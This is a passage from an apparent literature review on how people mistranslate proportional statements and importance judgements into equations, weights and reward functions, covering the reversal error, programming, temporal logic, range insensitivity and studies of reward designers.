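Repetition can reduce the error without teaching. Christianson, Mestre and Luke (2012), in *Practice Makes (Nearly) Perfect*, ran three experiments with 40, 36 and 36 university students, none of them mathematics majors. The students received no feedback on their answers, yet their accuracy rose almost to its maximum as they worked through the problems. Practice was the strongest predictor of a correct equation. Boudreaux and colleagues describe the experiments' evidence for an effect of word order as very weak, and think the improvement suggests that the error is not deeply entrenched for many students.

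Neither of Clement's accounts easily explains the improvement. A settled belief that S means "student" should not fade by itself, and someone who copies word order has no particular reason to stop if nobody tells them it is wrong. Perhaps people rely less on the wording after seeing the same relation phrased in several ways, which would fit the recommendation by Christianson and colleagues to vary the wording.

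Practice did not help every student in the Chinese study. Mo and colleagues classified students by speed and accuracy, and some did not fit a single strategy across the 16 questions. In that group, 54% of the seventh graders and 89% of the eighth graders began slowly and carefully but shifted to fast, literal answers, still getting the misleading sentences wrong. The older students in the group more often became faster and stayed correct.

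People who usually avoid the error can still make it under time pressure. Ventura-Campos and colleagues gave 20 people similar problems on an app and then in a brain scanner, where time to answer was limited. Five people who had solved most of the problems correctly on the app reversed most of those in the scanner. Those who made reversals in the scanner also showed more widespread brain activity, including in a region associated with processing meaning. This suggests that they were doing more than copying, but brain activity in 20 people is weak evidence of how people reason.

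### Language, wording or task

Language differences explain some of the disagreement between these studies. The Basque result is the clearest example, and Spanish speakers' preference for "times more than" is another. But language differences cannot explain why experiments in English disagree with one another.

Wording explains more of the reversals. Researchers tend to find small effects when they change only the order of the quantities and large ones when they swap one kind of sentence for another. The task also matters. Chinese eighth graders chose a reversed equation about twice as often as they wrote one, though this compares different pupils in different studies.

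Neither account explains all the results on its own. Word-order matching cannot explain the cows and the pig, or the Spanish reversals of sentences that give the correct equation when copied in order. The Basque result is a problem for static comparison, which also cannot explain why reversals fell from 21 to none when Lopez-Real rearranged a sentence. The best explanation is probably a tendency to keep the number with the larger quantity, which a phrase like "six times as many students" strengthens and a more equation-like sentence weakens. MacGregor and Stacey propose something similar, as do Landy and colleagues.

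### What the accounts would predict for weights

None of the people in these experiments were writing rewards, so what follows is inference. A designer might have to turn "a serious error is three times as bad as a minor one" into an equation between two penalties, S for a serious error and M for a minor one. The correct equation is S = 3M.

Strict word-order matching predicts few mistakes here, since translating the sentence word by word gives the correct equation, S = 3M. Reading in chunks, as Lopez-Real describes, could still produce the reversed equation, 3S = M. Static comparison also predicts 3S = M if the designer attaches the 3 to S, the larger penalty.

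If the designer starts from "three minor errors are as bad as one serious error", copying the sentence and picturing the errors both lead to 3M = S, which is correct for penalties. Both accounts therefore predict that people setting penalties will do better with a statement of exchange than with a comparison. In the classroom problem, the same habits lead to the wrong equation because the letters stand for counts. The results for the rhinos and elephants are the closest thing to a test of this prediction, and they agree with it.

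The format result also suggests that designers should reverse the relation less often when they fill in a ratio, such as w_A/w_B = 3, than when they complete a product, such as w_A = 3w_B. The ratio lets them leave the 3 with accuracy, as the ratio of the first weight to the second. If practice works as it did for Christianson and colleagues, the difference between the forms should be greatest for people who rarely set weights.

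## Experiments comparing equations with programs and formal logic

Reward functions usually end up as code, so it matters whether people make fewer mistakes when they write a proportional relation as a program than as an equation. Some of the researchers behind the students-and-professors tests studied this question. Clement, Lochhead and Soloway published the first comparison in *Positive effects of computer programming on students understanding of variables and equations* (1980) and another in 1982. According to Ehrlich, Soloway and Abbott (1982), in *Styles Of Thinking*, significantly more students answered correctly in both comparisons when they had to write a program.

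*Computational Thinking* (2018), a column Soloway co-wrote for THE Journal, describes the two versions of the task. Engineering undergraduates read that there are six times as many students as professors. In one version they wrote an equation, and in the other they wrote a program in BASIC, a simple programming language, to output the number of students from the number of professors typed in. Both versions need the relation S = 6P, but more undergraduates got it right in the program. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 200 times.

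The students wrote their programs on paper and never ran them, so they had no error messages or absurd output to help them notice mistakes. The advantage therefore came from the writing task itself. Running a program might catch further errors, but this experiment did not test that.

The researchers also filmed interviews with students who had failed to write the equation. Ehrlich and colleagues report that several of them could solve the same problem as a program, sometimes only minutes later, which a difference in ability between two groups can't explain.

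The 17 professional engineers showed the same contrast. Schoenfeld notes that they wrote the program a day after the equation, without having discussed the first problem. The second problem described a party with 11 beer drinkers for every six people drinking hard liquor. The engineers had started a programming course in the meantime, so more than the format had changed. All 17 wrote the program correctly, but with so few people, that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

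### Asking for a calculation

The two versions of the task differed in more than format. The program instructions gave the number of professors as the input and the number of students as the output. This suggests a line that begins "S =" and operates on P, a hint that was missing from the equation instructions.

Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether this wording was responsible. Using the sentence about four cheesecakes for every five strudels, they asked each student to write either an equation, a program that calculates the number of cheesecakes from the number of strudels, or a mathematical function that does the same calculation. The function task kept the wording of the program task but required no programming. Students who had never programmed got either the equation or the function task. The table shows how many answers were correct.

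| Group | Equation | Function | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken a programming course | 48 of 111 (43%) | 71 of 103 (69%) | 77 of 99 (78%) |
| Had never programmed | 73 of 122 (60%) | 82 of 122 (67%) | not asked |

Among the programmers, asking for a function raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. Asking for a program added another 9, but this further gain was not statistically significant. A specification may therefore get most of the benefit without being code, if it is enough to ask, "How do you calculate this number from that one?"

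The non-programmers gained only 7 points from the function wording, which was also not significant. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that the wording helps only people with programming experience, but the evidence for this is weak. The programmers gained 18 points more than the non-programmers, and the margin of error on that difference is almost as large.

Programmers scored 17 points lower than non-programmers on the plain equation, a gap that chance would produce only about once in a hundred times. Ehrlich and colleagues do not discuss this gap. Perhaps the two groups had different mathematical backgrounds. The two groups did about equally well with the function wording, so part of the programmers' large gain came from their low score on the equation.

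The most useful comparison for reward design is between programmers who wrote equations and programmers who wrote programs. Knowing how to program did not protect them from the reversal error unless they wrote the relation as a calculation. If the same holds for rewards, a skilled programmer who writes "3w_A = w_B" in a planning document is as likely to make the error as anyone else.

Writing a program protects only partly against errors, since 22 of the 99 programs were wrong. The counts combine reversals with other mistakes, although the usual wrong equation for this sentence is the reversed one.

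### Why a program might help

One proposed reason is the meaning of the equals sign, which people use loosely in statements like "3 feet = 1 yard". In BASIC, S = 6*P is an instruction to multiply P by six and store the result in S. Ehrlich and colleagues argue that this encourages people to treat an equation as an operation on numbers instead of a description of a scene. People who make the static-comparison error leave out this operation.

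BASIC also requires a sign for multiplication, as in 6*S, and such a sign reduced reversals in ordinary equations when Cooper tested it.

Programmers also learn to try out specific values and to break a calculation into steps. In the interviews, some students worked through their paper programs by hand with actual numbers. Others split the problem about the party in two. To find the number of liquor drinkers, H, from the number of beer drinkers, B, they wrote

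X = B * 6
H = X / 11.

With 22 beer drinkers, X is 132 and H is 12, which is correct. Neither line has to represent the whole relation, so there is less to reverse. THE Journal reports that the interviews gave some support to each explanation. Different students seem to have benefited for different reasons.

BASIC's syntax may also matter, because it allows only a single variable on the left of an assignment, so a student can't write the most common wrong answer, 6*S = P. If S is the required output, the only simple reversal left is S = P/6, and Laserna-Belenguer and colleagues found that people rarely write reversals as divisions. Writing a program could therefore prevent the error in the students-and-professors problem without improving anyone's understanding.

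That can't fully explain the results on the cheesecake problem. The correct line is C = 4/5*S, and the reversed line, C = 5/4*S, is also legal syntax and no harder to write. Programmers still did far better with programs than with equations.

Many modern programming languages have the same assignment rule, so a designer who writes w_A = 3*w_B in code has to decide which weight to calculate from the other. But much reward writing involves filling in a table without this kind of calculation, such as typing a 3 beside one criterion and a 1 beside another, or putting points in a rubric. None of these experiments tested that format.

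### Whether programming experience carries over to equations

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether people who had learned to program would do better on algebra word problems when nobody mentioned programming. They gave 17 problems, mixed with filler questions, to 32 people who had just finished a one-semester introductory programming course and 28 people who had never programmed. The two groups had similar mathematical experience. The programmers averaged 75% correct and the non-programmers 64.5%, a difference of slightly less than two problems.

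The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had not assigned people to the course at random, so those who took it may already have been better at such problems. Ehrlich and colleagues reply that a group with more general ability should have been ahead by about the same amount on every problem. They cite a set of questions in which people completed partly written equations in three forms.

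| Form of the equation | Example | Non-programmers correct | Programmers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 5C = 4S | 36% | 50% |
| Ratio | C/S = 4/5 | 68% | 78% |
| Single letter | C = 4/5 S | 36% | 59% |

Ehrlich and colleagues report that the programmers were reliably ahead only on the single-letter form, the one that programs use. This supports their argument only weakly, because the difference met only a lenient standard of significance (p < 0.10) and the programmers were also ahead on the other two forms. With about 30 people in each group, the pattern is compatible with a general advantage for programmers.

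Both groups did best when they completed a ratio, which agrees with the finding that people reverse fewer relations when they write a division. The non-programmers were right almost twice as often with a ratio as with either of the other forms, so ratios may help people set weights even if they have never written code.

Researchers at the time made much broader claims for programming, including that it would teach children to plan and reason rigorously. Pea and Kurland, in *On the Cognitive Effects of Learning Computer Programming*, found little evidence for these claims. They accept that students solved more algebra problems when they wrote programs, but call this effect "much more restricted" than a general improvement in problem solving. In one study they review, eleven boys spent two years learning Logo, a programming language for children, and using it in mathematics. They caught up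 with a comparison group on one mathematics test but fell behind on another.

Pea and Kurland blame part of the weak evidence on how little programming the students had learned. Most studies lasted between six weeks and a year, and someone who can barely write a working program may have little to apply elsewhere. *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) therefore compared 15 high school students in their second year of programming with students who had stopped after one year and students who had never started. Some tests had the same logical structure as a program but didn't look like one. In one of these, students worked out a person's tuition fee from a set of nested rules.

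Programming experience did not transfer to these tasks. But many of the students still had only a rudimentary understanding of programming after two years, so the result is weak evidence about experts such as professional reward designers, who have far more experience.

Later evidence is more favourable. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 539 results from 105 studies. On skills other than programming, people who had learned to program scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than those who had not. That difference would put the average programming student ahead of about 68% of the comparison group. Mathematical skills were among those that improved.

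Some of this benefit may not come from programming. The effects were larger when the comparison group received no alternative training, which suggests that some of the gain would come from extra teaching of any kind. They were also larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, so some disappointing results may be missing. The average covers skills as different as creative thinking and spatial reasoning, so although it makes some carry-over to algebra more plausible, it can't show that programmers reverse fewer proportional statements.

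THE Journal's column offers a way to reconcile these results. Writing a program may have helped students understand variables and equations while they were doing it, without their programming skills carrying over to algebra. If so, a team would gain more from writing its preferences as calculations than from hiring people who can code.

### Testing an equation with example numbers

Trying out values is the easiest of these habits to use without programming. Kim and colleagues built it into POETIC, an online equation editor for problems like the students-and-professors one. A user could enter sample values, such as 6 students and 1 professor, and see whether they satisfied the equation.

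Any nonzero pair of numbers that fits the sentence contradicts the reversed equation, so one such example is enough to expose a reversal. If S = 6P and 6S = P are both true, then P = 36P, which is possible only if P is zero.

Some students in their interviews had noticed such a conflict without understanding it, so Kim and colleagues added a second kind of feedback. The editor drew each variable as a room and used the equation to set the rooms' relative sizes. For S = 6P, the room for S was six times as large as the room for P. When a user also entered sample values, the editor put that many boxes in each room, so a wrong equation left empty space.

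The rooms depict the equation rather than the situation, and two findings support this choice. In the interviews, a diagram linking one cow to five pigs had made students more likely to reverse the relation. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sims-Knight and Kaput in which 60% of undergraduates got the students-and-professors problem wrong with a picture, compared with 37% without one. Students seemed to find it easier to understand a drawing of what the wrong equation would mean (five cows and one pig).

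To test the editor, Kim and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person first solved four problems without feedback, then four similar problems. For the second set, 50 people got no feedback, 50 got sample values, 50 got rooms, and 50 got both sample values and rooms. Of the wrong answers, 91% were reversals.

| Kind of problem | Example from the second set | Effect of the feedback |
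|---|---|---|
| Classic wording | a country sells four times as much wheat as corn | no significant effect |
| Heights and lengths | one river is three times as long as another | no significant effect |
| Familiar objects | 1 tabletop for every 4 legs | sample values helped |
| Uneven ratio | four cheesecakes for every five strudels | the two kinds of feedback helped together |

The combined feedback produced the largest gains. Correct answers rose from 12 of 50 to 24 of 50 on the problems about familiar objects, and from 9 of 50 to 22 of 50 on the problems with uneven ratios. More than half of the people still gave a wrong answer on each type of problem. Neither kind of feedback alone improved the results for uneven ratios.

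The first of these gains is hard to interpret because the two sets of problems were not equally difficult. The first problem about familiar objects involved the values of piles of pennies and dimes, and the second involved tables and legs. The other conditions used the same problems, so the comparison with them is better evidence than the doubling. In that comparison, sample values had a significant effect (p = 0.02).

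The most disappointing result was that the feedback did not help with the classic wording. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who solved these problems already understood them and needed no prompts, but that does not explain why the feedback did not help everyone else. On average, only 44% of answers to the classic problems were correct, compared with 86% for heights and lengths, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

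Some people saw that their numbers did not match but did not know what to do. One complained that "the interface forced me to write wrong answers to the question." Others may have rearranged the equation until the warning disappeared. That would produce a correct specification, which may be all a reward designer needs, but it would not prevent later errors.

People also spent longer on each problem when they had feedback. They averaged 50 seconds without it, 132 seconds with sample values, and 171 seconds with both kinds of feedback. The extra time may itself have helped, as it may have in Lopez-Real's test with lead-up questions.

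Kim and colleagues tested whether the improvement lasted. Two to six days later, 63 people solved four new problems without feedback, but only 21 of them had improved in the first experiment. Those who had seen the rooms did somewhat better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the sample was too small to settle the question.

The same kind of check should work for weights, although nobody in these experiments tried it. Suppose a designer thinks accuracy matters three times as much as brevity. Then an answer that gains 0.1 in accuracy and loses 0.3 in brevity should be as good as before. Under the intended score, 3A + B, the change is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Under the reversed score, A + 3B, it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the error should be easy to notice.

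The designer has to decide that the two answers should tie before looking at the weights, or the test can fail as Nicole's did. This is probably harder than in the students-and-professors problem, where the sentence determines which numbers are right, because a designer may have no firm opinion about how much brevity a small gain in accuracy is worth.

### Temporal logic

Engineers sometimes specify a machine's behaviour in formal logic instead of with numbers. Linear temporal logic, for example, adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. An engineer can use it to state that whenever an alarm sounds, a robot must eventually stop. The classic reversal error can't occur in such statements because they don't express proportions, but experiments with them still show how well people write and check specifications in a language with an exact meaning.

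In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied learners and researchers over two years, using three written surveys and a round of interviews. Participants translated English into formulas and formulas into English, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. Translating from English into logic, the task that most resembles writing a reward, was the most common source of errors.

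The misconceptions they describe mostly concern what the operators cover. Some people left out "always", for instance. Without it, the rule about the alarm applies only at the first moment, and the robot may ignore any later alarm. Others forgot that "p until q" requires q to happen eventually. The first mistake leaves out something an English speaker would take for granted, and the second adds a requirement the speaker did not intend.

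In temporal logic, the closest equivalent of a reversal would be swapping the two halves of a conditional. "Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot eventually stops" would become "whenever the robot stops, the alarm eventually sounds", which the robot could satisfy by never stopping. This resembles the classroom error only in that a relationship is reversed. The conditional has no number to attach to the wrong group, so a high error rate in temporal logic is not evidence of static comparison.

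Checking a finished specification is also difficult. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants read rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag and judged whether the rules would keep it safe and let it complete its task. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a related language that can also describe changing quantities such as distance. On average, participants were right 45% of the time.

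Participants were better at recognising valid specifications than at spotting invalid ones, because they tended to accept what they read. Those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. If reviewers of rewards share this tendency, reading the weights is a poor way to find a reversed ratio, even for an expert. Calculating the scores of two answers that should tie would be a better test, because a reversed ratio would give them different scores, and the reviewer would have to explain the difference.

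## Experiments on turning "more important" into numerical weights

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with conflicting merits, also ask which options should tie, but they use the answers to set the weights in the first place. Their experiments resemble reward writing more than the algebra problems do, because participants usually turn their own priorities into numbers instead of translating a sentence about students or cheesecakes.

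The usual scoring rule is the *additive value model*:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n.

Each v is an option's score on one attribute, such as safety or cost, and runs from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. Each w is the weight of one attribute, and the weights add up to 1. A rubric that awards points for each criterion has the same form, except that every v is 0 or 1.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, set out conditions that must hold for adding up scores to make sense. How someone ranks options that differ on some attributes must not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. A given improvement must also be worth the same whatever those levels are, so an extra point of safety must matter as much in an expensive car as in a cheap one.

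### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose a buyer says that safety is twice as important as cost, and an analyst sets w_S = 2/3 for safety and w_C = 1/3 for cost. The options differ by up to 10 points on a safety test and by up to $100 in cost. One safety point then adds (2/3)/10, or 1/15, to the total score. One dollar saved adds (1/3)/100, or 1/300, so a safety point is worth $20.

If the analyst keeps the same weights for a set of options that differ by up to $10,000, a dollar saved adds only 1/30,000 and a safety point is worth $2,000. In general,

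price of one unit of safety = (w_S / w_C) × (R_C / R_S),

where R_C and R_S are the ranges of cost and safety.

| Cost range | Safety weight | Cost weight | Price of one safety point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2/3 | 1/3 | $20 |
| $10,000 | 2/3 | 1/3 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | 1/51 | 50/51 | $20 |

The buyer's opinion of safety is the same in the first two rows, but the price of safety is a hundred times higher in the second. To keep the price at $20, the analyst has to give cost fifty times the weight of safety. "Safety is twice as important as cost" therefore doesn't determine the weights until someone specifies the sizes of the safety improvement and the saving being compared.

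Some reward functions multiply weights by raw measurements that haven't been converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Units then cause the same problem as ranges, because a penalty of 2 per metre is a thousand times as large as a penalty of 2 per kilometre.

### Range insensitivity

If the range of an attribute doubles and each unit is still worth the same, the attribute's weight should double relative to the other weights. People tend to change the weight too little or not at all, an error known as *range insensitivity*.

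Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested this with a simple problem. They told 34 psychology students that the experimenter considered gas mileage twice as important as a car's weight when choosing between three cars, which did 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon. The students then had to imagine that all three mileages doubled. The best mileage would still score 100 and the worst 0, but that scale would now cover twice the range, so the ratio of the importance weights had to rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Twenty-four students answered that the weights should not change, and only five gave the correct new weights.

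Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found much the same with job offers. According to Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, starting salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, while vacation ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should have doubled vacation's weight relative to salary, but it made almost no difference when people simply rated the importance of each attribute.

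Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, used an index to measure how far people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. The index is 0 if someone ignores the change and 1 if they adjust fully. With two attributes, it is the share of the required change in the weight ratio that the person makes. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

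Suppose cost starts with half the weight of safety and the cost range then doubles. The weight on cost should rise from 0.33 to 0.50, making it equal to the weight on safety. Someone with an index of 0.34 would raise it only to 0.40. A safety point originally worth $20 would now be worth about $30.

The size of the error depends on how the researcher obtains the weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber also estimated weights by regression, inferring them statistically from people's judgements of whole options. These weights adjusted more than those from direct questions about ratios, but still too little.

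People are also insensitive to amounts when they set prices instead of weights. Baron cites an experiment by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people said how much they would pay for car safety devices. On average, they offered only 20% more to reduce the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Someone who offers $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger one is paying $25 for each 1-in-100,000 reduction in the first case and $10 in the second.

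*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists twelve such mistakes and defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. By that definition, "safety is twice as important as cost" isn't a trade-off, because it specifies neither a gain nor a loss. Baron notes that Keeney, in a 1992 book, had already called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake".

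The people in these experiments may be making a mistake, or they may be answering a different question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt point out that people can rank attributes by importance before they see any options. They may therefore have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their answer when a particular set of options spans a wider or narrower one. On this view, the analyst makes the mistake by applying the answer to a different range.

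Monat therefore recommends asking people which prices they would call excellent and terrible, to fix the range, before using ordinary importance weights. But when von Nitzsch and Weber based weights on an "intuitive range", those weights were no better than weights for other ranges. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the ends of such a scale. Either way, a weight is safe to use only with the range its author had in mind, and a programmer who receives a list of weights may not know that range.

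### Swing weights and trade-off questions

*Swing weighting* replaces questions about importance with questions about specific improvements. The analyst asks the person to imagine an option with the worst level of every attribute and choose the attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings relative to it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

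Take a buyer who thinks a safety point is worth $20. A swing of 10 safety points is then worth $200, so with a cost range of $100 they should choose safety first and give cost 50 points, which produces weights of 2/3 for safety and 1/3 for cost. With a cost range of $10,000, they should choose cost first and give safety only 2 points, which produces the weights in the last row of the table above.

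In a *trade-off question*, the analyst asks directly for two options that the person likes equally. Suppose rents range from €600 to €1,500 a month and commutes from 5 to 15 km, two of the ranges that Sun and colleagues used. The analyst first asks whether the person would prefer a rent of €600 with a 15 km commute or a rent of €1,500 with a 5 km commute. If they choose the low rent, rent is the more important attribute over these ranges.

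The analyst then describes two apartments, one that costs €1,500 and is 5 km from work, and another that is 15 km away. The person lowers the rent of the distant apartment until the two are equally attractive. If they stop at €1,140, they have lowered the rent by €360, which is 0.4 of the €900 range. Assuming that every euro counts equally, the weight on the commute is 0.4 times the weight on rent, so the weights are about 0.29 for the commute and 0.71 for rent. The answer also implies a price of €36 per kilometre, which should stay the same if the ranges change.

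Both methods reduce range insensitivity substantially. Monat reports that in Fischer's experiments the index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. To explain this, Fischer proposes that people take more account of ranges when a task makes them compare differences on one attribute with differences on another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also reports that swing and trade-off weights respond more to range than direct ratios do.

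Baron and Greene reduced the insensitivity further by letting people choose both amounts. They asked people to name a tax increase and a percentage cut in land purchases for national parks that would matter equally, instead of asking what they would pay to prevent a 10% cut.

The remaining error can still change a decision. In an example from Monat, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100. The Cavalier is the cheapest by $100, but the Accord is the best on everything except price. The table shows their scores out of 10 when each attribute is scaled from the worst of the three cars to the best. The full adjustment assumes the buyer originally had an $8,000 price range in mind.

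| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (index 0) | 0.70 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Partial (index 0.62) | 0.51 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Full (index 1) | 0.18 | 8.2 | 1.8 |

With an index of 0.62, the same as for Fischer's swing weights, the Accord falls just short of winning. Monat built the example to expose the problem, giving a heavy weight to an attribute on which the options barely differ, so it provides little evidence of how often decisions go wrong. In an experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt with five options per problem, people's own revised weights led to a different best option than the correctly revised weights in only 3 of 40 cases.

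Monat also tested swing weights on 42 students and staff, using three cars priced within $200 of one another. Six people's weights ranked the cheapest car above one that cost $100 more but had slightly better mileage and style. Monat counts these as errors, although a buyer could reasonably prefer to keep the $100.

The weights themselves are better evidence of insensitivity. Among people whose importance weights and swing weights led to different rankings, the median importance weight on price was 0.36, when they had a range of about $10,000 in mind, and the median swing weight was 0.33, for a $200 swing. The price range had shrunk to a fiftieth of its size and the other ranges only to between a fifth and a third, so the weight on price should have fallen sharply. However, the group was small, and Monat singled it out because its members' answers disagreed.

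Trade-off questions also bias the weights, depending on which attribute people adjust. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to a shopping center. When participants adjusted their most important attribute to match the others, the attribute of middle importance received an average weight of 0.27. When they adjusted the other attributes to match the least important one, the middle attribute's average weight was 0.33. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by anchoring, in which people start from the worst level of an attribute and stop adjusting too soon.

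Using both sets of answers gave the middle attribute a weight of 0.30. Sun and colleagues conclude that combining the sets reduces the bias. But a combined weight would fall between the weights from each set even if both were wrong, and there are no known true weights to compare it with.

### Splitting an attribute

The number of attributes on the list also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, but somewhat less with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

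*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models this as another failure to adjust. People first divide the weight equally between the listed attributes, then adjust too little towards their real preferences. Suppose someone thinks safety deserves a third of the weight. If safety is one of three attributes, the equal division is right. If the list splits safety into braking and crash protection, there are four attributes and safety starts with half the weight. Someone who then adjusts halfway towards a third gives safety about 42%.

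Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against inferring individual bias from group averages, which tend towards equal weights. If half of a group gives safety a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, a weight that no one in the group gave.

Participants in these experiments did not write rubrics, but by analogy, a rubric with four criteria about accuracy and one about brevity may give accuracy more weight than its writer intended.

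### Range errors and reversals

In both range insensitivity and the reversal error, a person treats a number as a description of how much something matters, while the formula uses it as an exchange rate. Range insensitivity makes that rate too high or too low, and a reversal inverts it.

A range error can be larger than a reversal error. Reversing a twofold preference makes the ratio of the weights wrong by a factor of 4, but keeping the same weights when the cost range grew from $100 to $10,000 made the price of safety wrong by a factor of 100.

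The two errors can also look alike in a finished list of weights. With the $10,000 range, the correct weights give cost fifty times the weight of safety. A reviewer who knows only that the buyer called safety twice as important would probably think someone had swapped the weights. The reviewer therefore needs to know the ranges before treating weights that contradict the stated order of importance as evidence of a reversal.

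None of these studies measured how often people state one ratio and enter its inverse, although such a count may exist elsewhere. The closest result comes from the other experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, in which 20 students weighted attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants. The researchers then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for new weights. Of the 40 new weights on the changed attributes, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong one and 5 stayed the same.

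Guessing would produce about the same result. If students had understood the rule but applied it backwards, most of the changes would have been in the wrong direction. Because the required changes were also fairly small, many of the errors may just reflect the difficulty of giving the same weight twice.

Results on the gas-mileage problem were more suggestive when the researchers told another 35 students that the weights should change and asked how. Of the 21 who gave a usable new ratio, 14 changed it in the wrong direction. If the students had been guessing, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

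Some of those students may also have had a good reason to lower the weight on mileage, although the experimenter's scale required raising it, if they were thinking about fuel bills. Over 100 miles, a car that does 30 miles per gallon instead of 10 saves 6.7 gallons, while one that does 60 instead of 20 saves only 3.3.

Baron found answers that look more like true reversals but didn't count them. In one experiment, 53 people chose which of two differences mattered more, such as $10 on the price of a CD player or an hour of travel. They then gave the importance of the lesser difference as a percentage of the greater one's. Baron excluded those who answered "in the reverse way" and admits that the question was hard to understand. The statistical tests on these answers appear to cover 48 people, which suggests Baron excluded no more than five.

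Baron's method for finding inconsistent ratios could also catch some reversals. If A matters three times as much as B, and B twice as much as C, then A should matter six times as much as C. In one test, 63 people compared the side effects of cancer treatments. Whenever three of their answers were inconsistent, a computer showed which way each would have to move, and the person chose which to change. Halving the length or probability of a side effect should have halved their answers, giving a ratio of 0.5. The average ratio was 0.526 before the corrections and 0.505 afterwards.

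A single reversal would be much easier to notice than these small errors. If someone entered 1/3 for A against B but got the other two ratios right, the product would be 2/3 instead of 6. But someone who reversed all three would enter 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which are consistent. The check can therefore catch an occasional reversal but not habitual ones, and the Spanish trainee teachers' reversals looked habitual.

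## Observed sessions and audits of hand-written reward functions

Researchers have watched people write reward functions and have audited published ones. In both kinds of study, most of the rewards had serious faults. Usually the designer had set an amount wrong, and none of the studies shows a designer swapping two quantities.

### Thirty designers and a simple grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed 30 people as they designed a reward for a small simulated world. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or had passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were PhD students. Each session lasted an hour, and participants explained their reasoning as they worked. Each received $40, plus $10 if their trained agent finished in the top ten.

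The world, called Hungry Thirsty, is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, and at each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for one step, but it works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty. Thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step, and the agent then has to go back to the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

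Participants had to express this goal in four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A simple correct answer gives 1 to the two states without hunger and 0 to the other two, because the return then counts the steps without hunger. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They could see each agent's true score, its return under their own reward, and a map of where it spent its time.

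Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of food and water. Booth and colleagues calculated the best strategy under each reward directly, so poor agent training does not explain the failures.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were farther apart, in opposite corners. The program chose the corners at random for each new agent, with a one-in-three chance of opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents, the required minimum, had a 30% chance of never seeing the harder layout.

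Booth and colleagues also analysed what the participants said and found that 83% ranked the states by how good each one is and then chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time or how often the agent would visit a state.

### A reward for drinking forever

One participant, P25, thought it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. P25's four reward values followed that order.

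| State | P25's reward | A simple correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best strategy under P25's reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. For example, suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, and an agent that drinks at every step never becomes thirsty. That agent earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over 200 steps, and never eats.

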